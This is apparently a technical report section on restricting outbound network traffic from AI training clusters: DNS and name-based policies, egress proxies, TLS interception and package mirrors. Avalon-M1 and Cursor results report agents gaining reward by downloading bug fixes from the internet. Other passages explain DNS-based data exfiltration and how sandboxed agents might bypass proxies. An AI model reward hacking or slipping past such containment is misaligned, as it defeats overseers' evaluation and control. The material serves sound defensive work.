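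### Managed versions and the Kubernetes proposal

Google and Microsoft offer name-based rules in their managed Kubernetes services. Both translate names into addresses as Cilium does, and Microsoft's version runs on Cilium. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* describes a policy that lets a pod look up any name but connect only to the addresses of permitted names. Microsoft's version filters DNS lookups before it filters connections. NPEP-133 follows Google's approach and rules out DNS filtering.

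| Version | Lookups of names not on the list | What `*.example.com` covers | Stated limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cilium | Refused or answered, depending on the `dns` rules | One level, such as `a.example.com` | 50 addresses per name for each pod, adjustable |
| Google | Answered | One level | 50 addresses per policy |
| Microsoft | Not forwarded | "All subdomains", according to its documentation | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests per second |
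| NPEP-133 | Answered | Every level, such as `a.b.example.com` | Support for at least 100 addresses per name |

Microsoft handles DNS lookups in a separate agent, so they continue if the Cilium agent on a machine fails. Microsoft's version doesn't accept a bare star in the `dns` rules, so the example policy wouldn't work there until an administrator replaced the star with names. Replacing it is a nuisance at first but makes the policy safer.

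Amazon's Kubernetes service, EKS, had no name-based rules until December 2025. These rules work only on machines that a cluster launches in Auto Mode, in which Amazon manages more of the cluster (AWS, *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies*, 2025). On other EKS clusters, a laboratory needs Cilium or an egress proxy to permit destinations by name.

Because wildcards work differently, moving a policy from one system to another can change what it permits. Hugging Face's download hosts include cdn-lfs-us-1.hf.co and transfer.xethub.hf.co. In Cilium, `*.hf.co` matches only the first, so some downloads would fail. Under NPEP-133, it matches both, along with every other name under hf.co at any depth.

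The domain-name field in NPEP-133 was still experimental at the time of writing, and the proposal's status was "Implementable". The field belongs to ClusterNetworkPolicy, which Seetharaman announced in *Network Policy API v0.2.0 released* (June 2026). That release uses the version name v1alpha2, and the Kubernetes project warns that it may remove or incompatibly change a resource that hasn't reached beta. Plugins also don't have to support the field. A laboratory that needs name-based rules now should use its plugin's or provider's own format and expect to rewrite the policies later.

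For safety, the proposal permits names in allow rules only. A large service may have hundreds of addresses, and the plugin knows only those it has seen in DNS answers. If an allow rule lacks an address, the plugin blocks a legitimate connection and somebody complains, whereas a gap in a deny rule lets forbidden traffic through and probably nobody notices. Deny rules by name are technically possible, since the proposal's September 2023 survey lists two plugins that offered them, Antrea and OpenShift.

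Unlike a standard network policy or Google's version, an allow rule under NPEP-133 doesn't block other traffic by itself. It needs a lower-precedence deny rule that covers all IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. If both rules are in the Admin tier, teams can't add destinations through policies in their own namespaces, which helps a laboratory keep its list short. Permissions in the Admin tier should be narrow, though, because a matching allow rule there ends the evaluation, and a stricter policy in one namespace can't override it.

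### Restricting lookups

A DNS lookup can carry data out of the cluster even if no connection follows it. When a DNS service has no stored answer for a name, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can therefore see the names looked up under it, and the part of the name before the domain can be any short text. A pod with no permitted outside connections can still send data this way, because the cluster's DNS service forwards its lookups outside the cluster.

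A lookup can carry only a little data. If each carried 150 bytes, a six-kilobyte description of a training method would need about 40 lookups. Two terabytes of weights would need about 13 billion, which would take five months at 1,000 lookups a second. Lookups are therefore a much greater risk to algorithmic secrets and passwords than to the weights of a large model.

A DNS allowlist closes most of this route. The resolver, or a proxy in front of it, answers queries only for approved names and doesn't forward any others. In the Cilium policy above, an administrator would replace the star with the two names listed under `toFQDNs`. Published examples often omit this step. For example, the sample policy for AI agents in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) permits outside connections to a single model service but accepts lookups of every name, so a compromised agent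 could still send out data in its lookups.

Exact names are safer than wildcards here because a wildcard entry lets a job put any text in front of the domain. That text reaches only the domain's own servers, so the risk is minor if one company runs them all and larger if customers can control parts of the domain.

Jobs that send all outside traffic through an egress proxy don't need to look up outside names, since the proxy does it for them. Operators can therefore configure the jobs' DNS service to answer only for internal names, and any attempt to look up an outside name is then worth investigating. This arrangement is best for pods that hold unreleased weights.

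A laboratory can also filter at the resolver that serves its whole cloud network. AWS sells a service for this, Route 53 DNS Firewall, which it presents mainly as a way to block known malicious domains. The resolver's rules apply after the pod's, so a lookup fails if the pod's policy permits a name but the firewall doesn't. The firewall's list therefore has to include every name that any of the resolver's users needs, which makes it less precise than a pod's list.

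A laboratory still needs a default deny alongside the DNS allowlist, to stop connections made directly to numeric addresses.

### What the refusal log shows

In Cilium's *Standalone DNS Proxy (alpha)*, a test pod looks up a name that isn't on its list of permitted names and immediately gets the error "REFUSED". Cilium's proxy reports the request, the decision and any final response as separate events, so a laboratory can record the time, the pod and the name.

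The names are often enough to explain the refusal. If the same unfamiliar hostname appears in dozens of jobs on the day a library is upgraded, the new version probably downloads from a different host. A telemetry server appears at regular intervals in jobs that otherwise work. Hundreds of long, meaningless names under one domain suggest malware or an attempt to send out data, and someone should quickly inspect the pod requesting them.

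The log also contains a lot of noise, because pods usually try a short name with several internal endings before they try it alone. One lookup of `pypi.org` may first produce a refused lookup of `pypi.org.training.svc.cluster.local`. Administrators should filter out lookups with these internal endings before counting refusals. The log can't show connections made directly to an IP address, or what a job would have sent if the lookup had succeeded.

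### Faults that stop a job

How a job fails is a good clue to its cause. A refused DNS lookup fails at once, while a blocked connection usually hangs. In Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a pod that is allowed to contact only api.github.com tries support.github.com. The lookup succeeds because the `dns` rule accepts every name, and then the connection times out.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
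| --- | --- | --- |
| All lookups fail once the default deny applies | The DNS exception is missing or names the wrong DNS service | Correct the exception |
| One lookup fails at once with "refused" | The name isn't in the DNS allowlist | Find out whether the job needs the host |
| The lookup succeeds, then the connection times out | The connection rule lacks the name, or a wildcard doesn't cover it | Compare the exact hostname with the rule |
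| A job works for days, then can't reconnect | The program reuses an address that has expired | Make the program look up the name again |
| Connections to a large storage service fail now and then | The service has more addresses than the plugin retains | Raise the limit, or use a proxy |
| Lookups fail only in some container images | The image stops searching after one refusal | Change the refusal code |
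| On one machine, old connections work but new ones fail | The machine's DNS proxy is down | Restart the agent and find out why it failed |

Wildcards cause many of the timeouts. The pattern `*.github.com` doesn't cover github.com itself, because it requires something before the dot. People usually fix this by adding github.com but keep the pattern, which in Cilium's example also allows gist.github.com, where users can publish text. Listing the exact hosts avoids both problems.

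The fault with container images affects Alpine Linux, a small operating system that many images use. When Cilium refuses a lookup with an internal ending, Alpine stops without trying the plain name. Administrators can set Cilium to reply that the name doesn't exist, and Alpine then continues to the next ending. But a researcher whose host isn't on the permitted list then sees the same error as if they had mistyped its name.

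An attack can also make the DNS proxy fail. GitLab's *CVE-2025-23028* (2025) describes a flaw that let an outsider crash Cilium's agents with a crafted DNS response. The rules stayed in force, but pods with name-based rules had trouble making new connections. On CoreWeave's clusters, a name-based rule can break all lookups even without an attack, because Cilium's DNS proxy works there only after CoreWeave changes a default setting that customers can't change themselves.

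### Faults that let traffic through

No job fails when a rule permits too much, so these faults can last for years. The most serious occurs when several sites share an address, which defeats these name-based rules as well as numeric ones. Google gives the example of a rule that permits compute.googleapis.com and so also permits the other Google Cloud services at the same addresses, including cloud storage, where anyone with an account can upload data. Content delivery networks cause the same problem because they serve many companies' sites from shared machines, and NPEP-133 lists detecting such traffic among the things it doesn't attempt. Before approving a name, a reviewer should find out whether it has its own addresses. If it doesn't, the laboratory needs a control that checks the name on each connection.

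Stale entries have a similar effect, because while an address stays open after its DNS answer has expired, the site may move and another customer may take over the address. The risk in any one hour is small, and shortening the entries' minimum lifetime reduces it. The logs also become less useful. A Cilium user reported in a GitHub discussion that Cilium's flow records labelled long-lived connections "world" instead of giving the hostname, because the DNS answer had expired.

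Removing a permission may not end the connections it allowed. Cilium interrupts them, Google leaves them running until they close, and under the standard Kubernetes policy the behavior depends on the plugin. If a job has network access during setup but not during the run, a connection opened during setup could outlast the rule that permitted it. Starting the run in a new pod, with the strict policy already in place, avoids the problem.

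A wildcard can also permit more than its author intended. Cilium lets a star stand for part of a name, so the pattern `*pypi.org`, without a dot after the star, would match any domain ending in `pypi.org`, including one that someone else registers later. NPEP-133 accepts a star only as the whole first part of a name, which prevents this mistake.

Encrypted DNS is mainly dangerous when an administrator permits it to fix a broken job. Some software encrypts its lookups and sends them to a public resolver, often on the same port as ordinary web traffic. Cilium's proxy can't read those lookups, so it never permits the addresses they return. Under a default deny, the lookup itself normally fails too, because nobody has permitted the resolver, so the job breaks without leaking data. But if an administrator then permits the public resolver, every pod under that rule can look up any name without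 it appearing in the refusal log, and can send data in those lookups. It is better to switch off encrypted DNS in the job's image. The plugins are unlikely to support encrypted DNS soon. Microsoft's 2025 slide deck *Implementing In-Kernel toFQDN Policies with Cilium & eBPF* lists it among the next steps, with a question mark.

Encrypted server names affect firewalls that read the server name in a job's opening TLS message. Cilium's name-based rules don't read it, so they are unaffected. When the name is encrypted, the firewall sees only a general name belonging to the hosting company. Permitting that name would open every site the company hides behind it, so administrators should leave it off the list. Software normally gets the encryption key from a type of DNS record, so a resolver that withholds those records makes ordinary programs send the server name in readable form. Cilium's DNS rules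 can't withhold them because they filter lookups by name, not by record type. An egress proxy is less exposed, since the job has to give it a hostname before any encryption begins.

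## Running an egress proxy

The name-based rules in Cilium and the managed Kubernetes services check IP addresses, so they can't distinguish between two sites that share an address. An egress proxy can tell them apart because it receives a hostname with every request. Adding TLS interception allows rules about paths and methods, but it adds work and new risks.

### From the job to the outside server

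Suppose the fine-tuning job runs pip in a cluster whose network policy permits only internal DNS lookups and connections to the proxy.

1. **Finding the proxy.** Pip reads the proxy's address from `HTTPS_PROXY`, an environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts). Most tools read this variable, according to agentgateway's *Egress proxy*, the documentation of one such proxy.
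2. **Requesting a tunnel.** Pip connects to the proxy and sends the line `CONNECT pypi.org:443`.
3. **Identification.** The proxy works out which job sent the request and selects that job's rules.
4. **Decision.** The proxy compares the hostname and port with the rules, and either continues or returns an error.
5. **Lookup.** The proxy looks up pypi.org. It should refuse the request if the answer is an internal address, since the proxy may be able to reach internal systems that the job can't.
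6. **Connection.** The proxy connects to pypi.org, and pip sets up TLS with the site through the tunnel.
7. **Record.** The proxy logs its decision and, when the connection closes, how much data went each way.

Stripe, a payments company, publishes a proxy called Smokescreen that checks for internal addresses. This stops attackers from using Stripe's webhooks, the automatic messages it sends to other companies' servers, to scan Stripe's internal network.

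*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes a stricter proxy, used in SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents. The proxy also reads the server name in the job's opening TLS message and rejects the connection if that name doesn't match the host it approved. Without this check, a job could use an approved hostname to reach another site at the same address. Firewall rules stop the proxy from reaching private addresses, which limits the damage if someone takes over the proxy.

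Some programs ignore `HTTPS_PROXY`. Java programs usually take their proxy settings from Java's own properties, and git doesn't use the variable when it connects over SSH. These programs try to connect directly and hang because the network policy drops their packets. The image also needs `NO_PROXY`, which lists the internal hosts that jobs should contact directly. Without it, a training job may send all its storage traffic through the proxy and slow down everyone else's downloads.

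### Identifying the job

Jobs can have separate allowlists only if the proxy can tell which job sent each request. The easiest identifier is the request's source address, but Kubernetes reuses pod addresses, and jobs that use host networking on the same machine share that machine's address.

Smokescreen normally identifies clients by their certificates. When a client connects, the proxy verifies its certificate, reads the client's identity from it and checks the requested destination against that client's list. Any code running in a job can usually read the job's certificate, so the certificate identifies the job as a whole. A copy would also work from another job, so certificates should expire soon after the job ends.

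*Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents on one machine, gives each sandbox its own connection point on the proxy. The proxy identifies each agent by its connection point, so a compromised process can't change its identity by editing its request headers. On Linux, each sandbox can see the others' connection points, so every connection must also present a random token unique to its sandbox.

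Keeping the job's own software out of the process is safer still. The company Reflection did this when it trained its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate component for each sandbox that receives the sandbox's packets and re-creates only the traffic that the policy permits. The component sends this traffic to a shared egress service through CONNECT tunnels that carry the sandbox's identity, and the service logs requests by sandbox.

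### Reading the log

The hosting company Fly.io reproduces a log entry from a running proxy in its guide *Smokescreen*. The entry gives the time, the requested host and port, the address the proxy found for it, and the client's role and project. It also has three fields about the decision:

- `allow=true`
- `decision_reason="rule has allow and report policy"`
- `enforce_would_deny=true`

Smokescreen calls its audit mode "report". In this mode, a log entry with `enforce_would_deny=true` means that the proxy let the connection through but would have refused it if it had been enforcing the rules. Counting these entries shows how many connections would fail on the day enforcement starts. Each role has its own setting, so short jobs can move to enforcement before long ones.

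The paths an intercepting proxy logs sometimes contain secrets, because many storage services put a temporary access token in the download link. The proxy should remove these tokens before it writes the log entry. Otherwise, anyone who can read the log can use the links until they expire.

### Rules for hosts and rules for paths

Without decryption, an allowed domain gives access to the whole service, as Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge of their own proxy.

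Interception makes narrower rules possible. In GitHub's firewall for AI agents, an administrator can switch on "SSL bump", another name for TLS interception, and then write rules for URLs. An example in GitHub's *Network Permissions* permits `https://github.com/githubnext/*`, which covers one organisation's pages instead of the whole site.

| Aim | Effect of a host rule | Effect of a path and method rule |
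| --- | --- | --- |
| Permit one organisation's code on github.com | Permits everybody's code | Permits paths that begin with the organisation's name |
| Permit models but not datasets from huggingface.co | Permits both | Refuses the dataset paths |
| Permit Go packages except the one a model has to repair | Permits all of them | Refuses that package's paths |
| Permit reading but not writing | Permits both | Permits GET only, which works if the service uses GET for all its reads |

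The last aim is the hardest to achieve on code hosts, which use POST for some downloads as well as for uploads.

*AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that controls what coding agents may do on a developer's machine, also checks the body of each request when deciding whether to allow it. A rule that checks the body can catch a password sent as plain text, but not one that the job encrypted first.

Path rules need more upkeep than host rules because they can break when a service reorganizes its URLs. They are also of little use on storage hosts, where the path may be a long identifier that doesn't name the repository or dataset. The proxy has to apply rules for these downloads at the main site, which issues the link to the storage host. It also has to convert each path to a standard form before comparing it with the rules, because web servers often accept several spellings of the same path.

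### The costs of interception

When a job connects to pypi.org through an intercepting proxy, the proxy generates and presents its own certificate for pypi.org, signed by the laboratory's certificate authority. Ordinary software doesn't trust that authority by default, so someone has to add its certificate to every container image.

Adding the proxy's certificate to the operating system's list of trusted authorities isn't enough. Reflection also had to add it to language-specific lists and configure common package managers to use it. Python's `requests` library, for example, uses a list from a separate package by default, and Java keeps its own. Researchers who bring their own images will get certificate errors until they do the same work. A common quick fix is to switch off certificate checking in the program, but this lets anyone between the job and the proxy impersonate any site. It is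 better to provide a base image with the certificate already in the right places.

Some programs use certificate pinning. They accept only particular certificates or keys for a site, so they reject the proxy's certificate whatever the image contains. The Beam report describes strict pinning as incompatible with interception. The laboratory has to replace such a program, do without it, or exempt its destination from decryption and apply a host rule there.

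Interception also makes the proxy a more valuable target. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026), which describes a research proxy that runs on a user's own computer, explains two of the dangers. The proxy holds every request and response in readable form, and anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate any site to a machine that trusts that key, including sites whose traffic bypasses the proxy. On a personal computer this adds fairly little risk, because an attacker who controls the proxy probably already controls the whole computer. A cluster's proxy serves thousands of jobs, so a break-in exposes the passwords and access tokens they all send to outside services.

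The proxy must also check the real site's certificate, because the job receives only the proxy's substitute. If that check is faulty, every job behind the proxy may connect to a forged site.

A laboratory can reduce these costs by decrypting only traffic to hosts that have path rules and leaving the rest encrypted. It can also keep credentials out of the jobs. In SplitBench, a separate relay forwards the agent's requests to its model provider and adds the provider's key itself, so the agent never has a key that it could use elsewhere. By default, the relay forwards only requests to run the model. This blocks access to the provider's file storage, where an agent in one test could leave notes for an agent in another, and to provider-run tools such as web search, whose traffic wouldn't pass through the proxy. The relay still holds the key, so it needs as much protection as the proxy.

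### Blocking every other route

A proxy controls only the traffic that reaches it. A program can ignore `HTTPS_PROXY`, and code running in the job can delete the variable. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to fix software bugs, makes this distinction: "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." The variable only directs software that honors it, so the network has to block outbound traffic that bypasses the proxy.

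In Arctic-SWE, a network policy blocks direct outbound traffic and the cloud metadata addresses. Each sandbox can reach only a tunnel back to the training system and a package proxy that requires authentication. When a sandbox starts, it tries to connect to three metadata addresses, and if any connection succeeds, the attempt at the task fails immediately. This test would reveal a network plugin that doesn't enforce policies, but it covers only the metadata addresses. A second test, against an ordinary outside server, would check whether other direct outbound traffic is blocked too.

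Silent failures of this kind happen. The Arctic-SWE team also removes later changes from each task's git history, because those changes include the solution. An earlier run went 240 steps without this protection before a check of the result showed it was missing.

Other systems enforce the same restriction at different points. AgentBouncer checks each program's request to open a connection and permits only connections to the proxy or within the machine. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, gives its sandbox no outside network, only a socket connected to the proxy. Deleting the proxy variable in such a sandbox leaves the program with no connection. On a Kubernetes cluster, the default-deny policy, with its exception for the proxy, has the same effect on every pod it covers, unless another policy allows another destination.

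Strict blocking also breaks some legitimate work. Nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard bug-fixing benchmark, have official tests that contact outside servers. These tests time out in Arctic-SWE's sandboxes even when the model's solution is correct, so Liu and colleagues left the nine tasks out of their scores.

### SNAS: a packet filter and a separate proxy

The cloud data company Snowflake uses a system called SNAS to control outbound connections from its customers' code. Programs open ordinary connections and the network carries the packets to the proxy, so programs need neither proxy settings nor proxy support. The design also assumes that an attacker may take over the machine running the customer's code.

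*SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a central service looks up the hostnames that the customer has permitted and turns them into a list of addresses and ports before a job starts. The service signs the list and sends copies to the machine that will run the job and to a separate group of proxies. Only the central service holds the signing key.

The job runs in a sandbox with its own virtual network connection. At the machine's end of that connection, outside the sandbox, a small program compares every packet's address and port with the list of permitted destinations. The program uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running checked code inside the kernel. The machine wraps each permitted packet in another packet addressed to a proxy and labelled with the job's policy number. The proxy unwraps the packet, rechecks the destination against its own signed copy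 of the list, and sends the packet on.

An attacker who controls a machine could disable the machine's own check or edit its copy of the list of permitted destinations. The proxy would still block packets to unlisted destinations, because the attacker can't alter the proxy's copy or sign a new list. The proxy also checks that each machine is allowed to run jobs for the customer's account.

In production, the packet check took under 10 microseconds in 90% of measurements and under 50 microseconds in 99%, and wrapping the packet added a few more. A single connection reached over 90% of the network card's maximum speed. Sharma and colleagues compared this with a proxy running as an ordinary program, which had about ten times the overhead per request. The trip across the network to the proxy takes longer than the check, but that hardly matters for a job that downloads packages or a dataset.

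Snowflake has run the system for two years and has not seen a violation get past both checks. This is encouraging, but an unnoticed attack wouldn't be in the record, and Sharma and colleagues say it is not a formal guarantee.

SNAS trades some precision for speed. It checks only addresses and ports, so it can't distinguish between two sites at the same address or apply rules to paths. A job's policy also can't change while the job runs, so a website that moved to a new address during a week of training would become unreachable, and access needed only for setup would last until the job ended. But SNAS needs no certificates in the images and leaves the customer's encryption intact. A research laboratory could use a packet filter like Snowflake's to force all traffic to the proxies, and intercept traffic there only for the few hosts that need path rules.

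### Avalon-M1: tighter rules after setup

Avalon-M1, a project of the company General Reasoning, trains groups of AI agents to work together. Its egress rules are meant mainly to stop the agents from cheating. Many of the training tasks involve fixing a bug in public software, and the real fix is on the internet.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing one source of answers sent the agents to another. After the team deleted the later changes from the repositories' git histories, 24 of 66 audited sessions on one set of tasks downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest, and earned about 87% of all the reward, so training would have taught the model mostly to look up answers. On another set of tasks, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from network downloads.

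The audit compares sessions in which the model chose to cheat with sessions in which it didn't, so it can't show exactly how much the downloads raised the scores. The software company Cursor has better evidence, which Liu and colleagues summarise. When Cursor blocked both the git history and general internet access, one leading model's score on a bug-fixing benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because Cursor blocked both at once, the results don't show how much of each fall came from blocking internet access.

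General Reasoning turned the network off where it could, but setup copies repositories and installs packages, and some tasks need packages or models later on. It therefore gave each sandbox a policy in its egress proxy. The agents have administrator rights inside the sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there, so General Reasoning keeps the rules in the proxy and in a Kubernetes network policy, where the agents can't change them.

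A policy begins with an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. It then lists named presets, which are ready-made groups of permissions for common sources such as PyPI, npm, Ubuntu packages, Go modules and Hugging Face's download hosts. A final rule denies everything else. The proxy must decrypt each connection to apply the rules to the requests inside it, so this design has all the drawbacks of interception.

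When the proxy refuses a request, it immediately returns a 403 error with the reason, whereas a network-level block may leave a program waiting for minutes. A researcher who sees the reason can request access to the right host, or realise that the task wasn't supposed to contact the blocked one. Policies can also run in audit mode.

The proxy can also change a sandbox's policy while the sandbox is running. Setup runs under a loose policy, and the system switches to a stricter one before the agents' first command. The switch isn't complete until the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every connection that began under the old one, including those still waiting for a reply. This keeps setup connections from outlasting their permission, and it doesn't require a new pod. Files that setup downloaded remain available, so setup must not leave the answer on the disk.

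### The order of the rules

Suppose a training job asks a model to repair a Go library hosted publicly at github.com/example/parser. To build the library, the job needs other packages from proxy.golang.org, Go's public package service. The same service also offers later versions of the library, which contain the fix, and copies under other owners' names, which can contain it too. Zarov and colleagues found this problem in their Go tasks and put rules denying the library and its copies before the Go preset.

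This policy follows their approach, with made-up names. The proxy starts at the top and applies the first rule that matches.

| Order | Action | Method | Host | Path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deny | Any | proxy.golang.org | `/github.com/example/parser/*` |
| 2 | Deny | Any | proxy.golang.org | `/github.com/another-owner/parser/*` |
| 3 | Allow (Go preset) | GET | proxy.golang.org, sum.golang.org | Any |
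| 4 | Deny | Any | Any | Any |

The second host in the preset, sum.golang.org, supplies checksums that Go uses to verify its downloads. Suppose someone adds the preset at the top of the list because builds are failing and the top seems the obvious place.

| Request | Order shown above | Preset moved to the top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GET another package from proxy.golang.org | Rule 3 allows it | The preset allows it |
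| GET a later version of the library from proxy.golang.org | Rule 1 refuses it | The preset allows it |
| GET the fix from github.com | Rule 4 refuses it | The final rule refuses it |
| POST data to proxy.golang.org | Rule 4 refuses it | The final rule refuses it |

Only the second request's result changes, but that request is the one the first rule was meant to block. The preset matches every GET request to proxy.golang.org, so the proxy never reaches the two deny rules. They remain in the file, where a reviewer may see them and assume they work. The builds succeed and the model's scores rise, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

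Avalon-M1's format makes this mistake difficult because presets always come after a task's own rules, but a broad permission among the task's rules could still cause it. A laboratory can catch the error automatically by rejecting any policy in which an earlier rule completely covers a later one with the opposite effect. Whenever the policy changes, the laboratory should also send a test request for each denial and confirm that the proxy refuses the request for the expected reason.

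Even in the right order, the two denials are a small blocklist. Someone has to find every copy of the library, and anyone can make a new one. A stricter policy would drop the preset and allow only the packages and versions listed in the library's own dependency files. That policy is longer, but a program can generate it from those files, and it wouldn't need to change when someone makes a new copy of the library.

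Moving a policy to another product can reverse its effect, because products resolve conflicts between allow and deny rules differently. In Cilium, a deny rule overrides an allow rule wherever it appears. In a sample Smokescreen configuration from Convoy, a company that makes webhook software, a client can still reach a site on its own allowlist even if the global list denies it. Administrators should therefore repeat the test requests from each class of job after moving a policy.

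## Replacing outside hosts with internal mirrors

An egress proxy limits which outside hosts a job may contact, but the job still connects to the permitted ones. When jobs only download from a host, as with packages and models, a laboratory can take that host off the jobs' allowlist by running an internal mirror. The mirror fetches each item once and serves the stored copy to every job that requests it. Only the mirror then needs an outside connection for these downloads, which also makes it a good target for an attacker, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

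### The fine-tuning job with a mirror

Pip has a setting for the server it gets packages from. If an administrator changes it from pypi.org to the mirror, installing NumPy goes like this:

1. Pip asks the mirror for the page of links to NumPy's files.
2. The mirror returns its stored copy of the page. If it has none, or the copy is old, it first fetches the page from pypi.org.
3. The links on the mirror's version of the page lead back to the mirror, so pip asks the mirror for the file too.
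4. If this is the first request for the file, the mirror fetches it from files.pythonhosted.org and stores it. It then sends the file to pip.

The job contacts neither outside host, so its network policy only needs to permit the mirror. LLNL (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory) changed the setting for all its users at once, and they type the same pip commands as before. A program that has pypi.org written into its code will still try to contact that site, and will fail if the network policy denies connections by default.

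Container images take a little more work, because an image's full name normally includes the address of the server that holds it. Microsoft's *Nexus Shared Service*, a guide to the package server in its Azure research environment, tells users to put the internal server's address at the front of the name. Administrators can instead configure each machine's container software to redirect requests for the public registry to the mirror, so researchers don't have to edit anything. In both cases, the machine's own network rules, not the job's, have to permit access to the mirror.

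Hugging Face's download library reads its server's address from the environment variable `HF_ENDPOINT`, which can be set to a mirror's address. A mirror saves a lot of traffic because one model may fill hundreds of gigabytes. It can also help with Hugging Face's request limits, since hundreds of jobs behind a shared address may look like one very busy client. Plushcap's *Hugging Face on JFrog Artifactory*, a summary of Hugging Face's own guide for companies, lists errors from these limits among the main difficulties. A model mirror also needs some upkeep. According to the guide, companies should move their mirrors to a new format by June 2026.

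Mirrors for packages, images, models and datasets would replace twelve of the job's seventeen outside hostnames with a few internal ones. The other five belong to GitHub and the experiment tracker. Web pages can also come from a stored copy, as they now do in OpenAI's frontier training.

### Caches, full copies and approved packages

An on-demand cache fetches an item when a job first asks for it. Researchers can get everything the source offers, and the server stores only what somebody has used. Posit's *PyPI Mirror*, the manual for a commercial package server, suggests 50 gigabytes of storage to start with, or at least 500 for users of deep-learning packages. However, a job's request can still make the cache send one outside the cluster, so a compromised job has some influence over what the cache sends out.

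A full copy updates on a schedule, so the jobs' requests don't affect what it downloads. Posit puts the whole Python Package Index at more than 20 terabytes. According to Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design*, the first download can take two weeks. A full copy of Hugging Face would be far larger and isn't practical, so a model mirror has to be a cache or a selection of models.

A laboratory can also limit a mirror to approved packages. The limit works with either way of fetching, and it can apply to only some sources. According to Meta's *Features and workflows*, users of the company's secure environment for outside researchers may install Python packages from the public index but may download only approved models from Hugging Face.

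| | On-demand cache | Full copy | Approved packages only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage for Python packages | 50 to 500 gigabytes or more | Over 20 terabytes | Depends on the list, usually small |
| Wait for a new package | None | Until the next update | Until someone approves it, then possibly the next update |
| Can a job's request trigger outside traffic? | Yes | No | Only if the mirror fetches on demand |
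| Main work for staff | Running the server | Storage and updates | Reviewing requests and dependencies |

LLNL's cache on the unclassified network fetches packages on demand, and about once a day the laboratory copies the whole cache to the classified network. The classified side can then use any package already fetched on the unclassified side, without making outside requests. An AI laboratory could do the same, with a cache for ordinary research and a daily copy for the jobs that hold unreleased weights. A researcher who needed a new package in one of those jobs would install it on the ordinary side first and wait for the next copy.

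A mirror stores its own copies of packages. If the public index removes a malicious package, the mirror may keep serving it until an administrator deletes it there too.

### The Data Safe Haven's rules

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has published detailed rules for choosing among these arrangements. Its Data Safe Haven is a design for isolated environments in which researchers analyse sensitive data, such as medical records. The institute worries about personal data leaving and an AI laboratory about model weights, but researchers at both need outside packages.

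*Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) sorts projects into five tiers by how much harm a leak could do.

| Tier | Typical data | Packages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | Public, or intended for publication | Directly from the internet |
| 2 | Personal data with identities reliably disguised; confidential data of low sensitivity | Every package, from a mirror no more than six weeks behind |
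| 3 | Personal data; sensitive commercial data | Approved packages only |
| 4 | Data whose release could endanger people, or that a foreign state might target | Approved packages only |

Environments at Tier 2 and above have no outside network access. The delay at Tier 2 gives other people time to discover that a new release is malicious. A longer delay would hold back security fixes and annoy researchers, who often want the newest version. Arenas and colleagues therefore limit the delay to six weeks and send critical security updates through faster. For Tier 3, they recommend choosing packages by properties that are easy to check, such as the number of developers and users, whether the source code is available, and how often updates appear.

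In Data Safe Haven's *Turing security configuration*, a later description of the institute's settings, Tier 2 can still use every Python and R package, while Tier 3 can use only those on a list agreed in advance. The list is a text file with one package name per line. It must include the packages' dependencies, so the example in Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists* needs eight lines to permit three R packages. Because the file doesn't specify versions, approving a package also approves its later releases, including any that an attacker manages to publish. Several British research environments share a register on GitHub that records each package's approved version and the dates of approval and any withdrawal.

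A researcher who wants a package added answers three questions, set out in Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy*:

- Is it the most widely supported package for the purpose?
- What would it make possible that isn't possible now, and what are the alternatives?
- What risks might it or its dependencies bring?

The reviewers aim to approve requests unless a security concern outweighs the benefit, and they must explain any refusal. They watch for lookalike names and for packages used to bring in data, since anyone can upload arbitrary files to the Python Package Index without review. In an AI cluster, those files could contain the answers to a benchmark.

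The policy rates the overall risk from packages as low, partly on the assumption that the approved researchers are trustworthy. A laboratory can't assume that about code written by a model, so it shouldn't adopt the rating even if it adopts the rules.

### Delays and complaints

Even approved packages take time to become available. After the Data Safe Haven's reviewers accept a package, the administrators of each environment decide whether to adopt the new list, and a mirror doesn't offer the package until its next update. If the mirror updates weekly, waiting for that update adds an average of three and a half days.

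RSE TRE Community's *How best to whitelist software packages for secure environments* (2022) contains notes from a meeting of staff who run such environments. The notes record that the Turing had to know in advance which tools a project would need. Every package on its list had several versions, each with different dependencies, and maintaining the list became "cumbersome". Someone at the meeting added that by the time researchers want to start work, it is too late to begin checking and installing packages.

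Operators at another session reported that researchers "put up with the limitations" because they had no other way to reach the data (RSE TRE Community's *Managing software/package install and licences on secure environments without internet access* (2022)). An AI researcher often does have another way, such as a laptop or a less restricted cluster. Arenas and colleagues call it a "workaround breach" when well-meaning researchers get round a control that seems pointless to them, for example by copying data to their own machines. They warn that treating data as more sensitive than it is makes this more likely.

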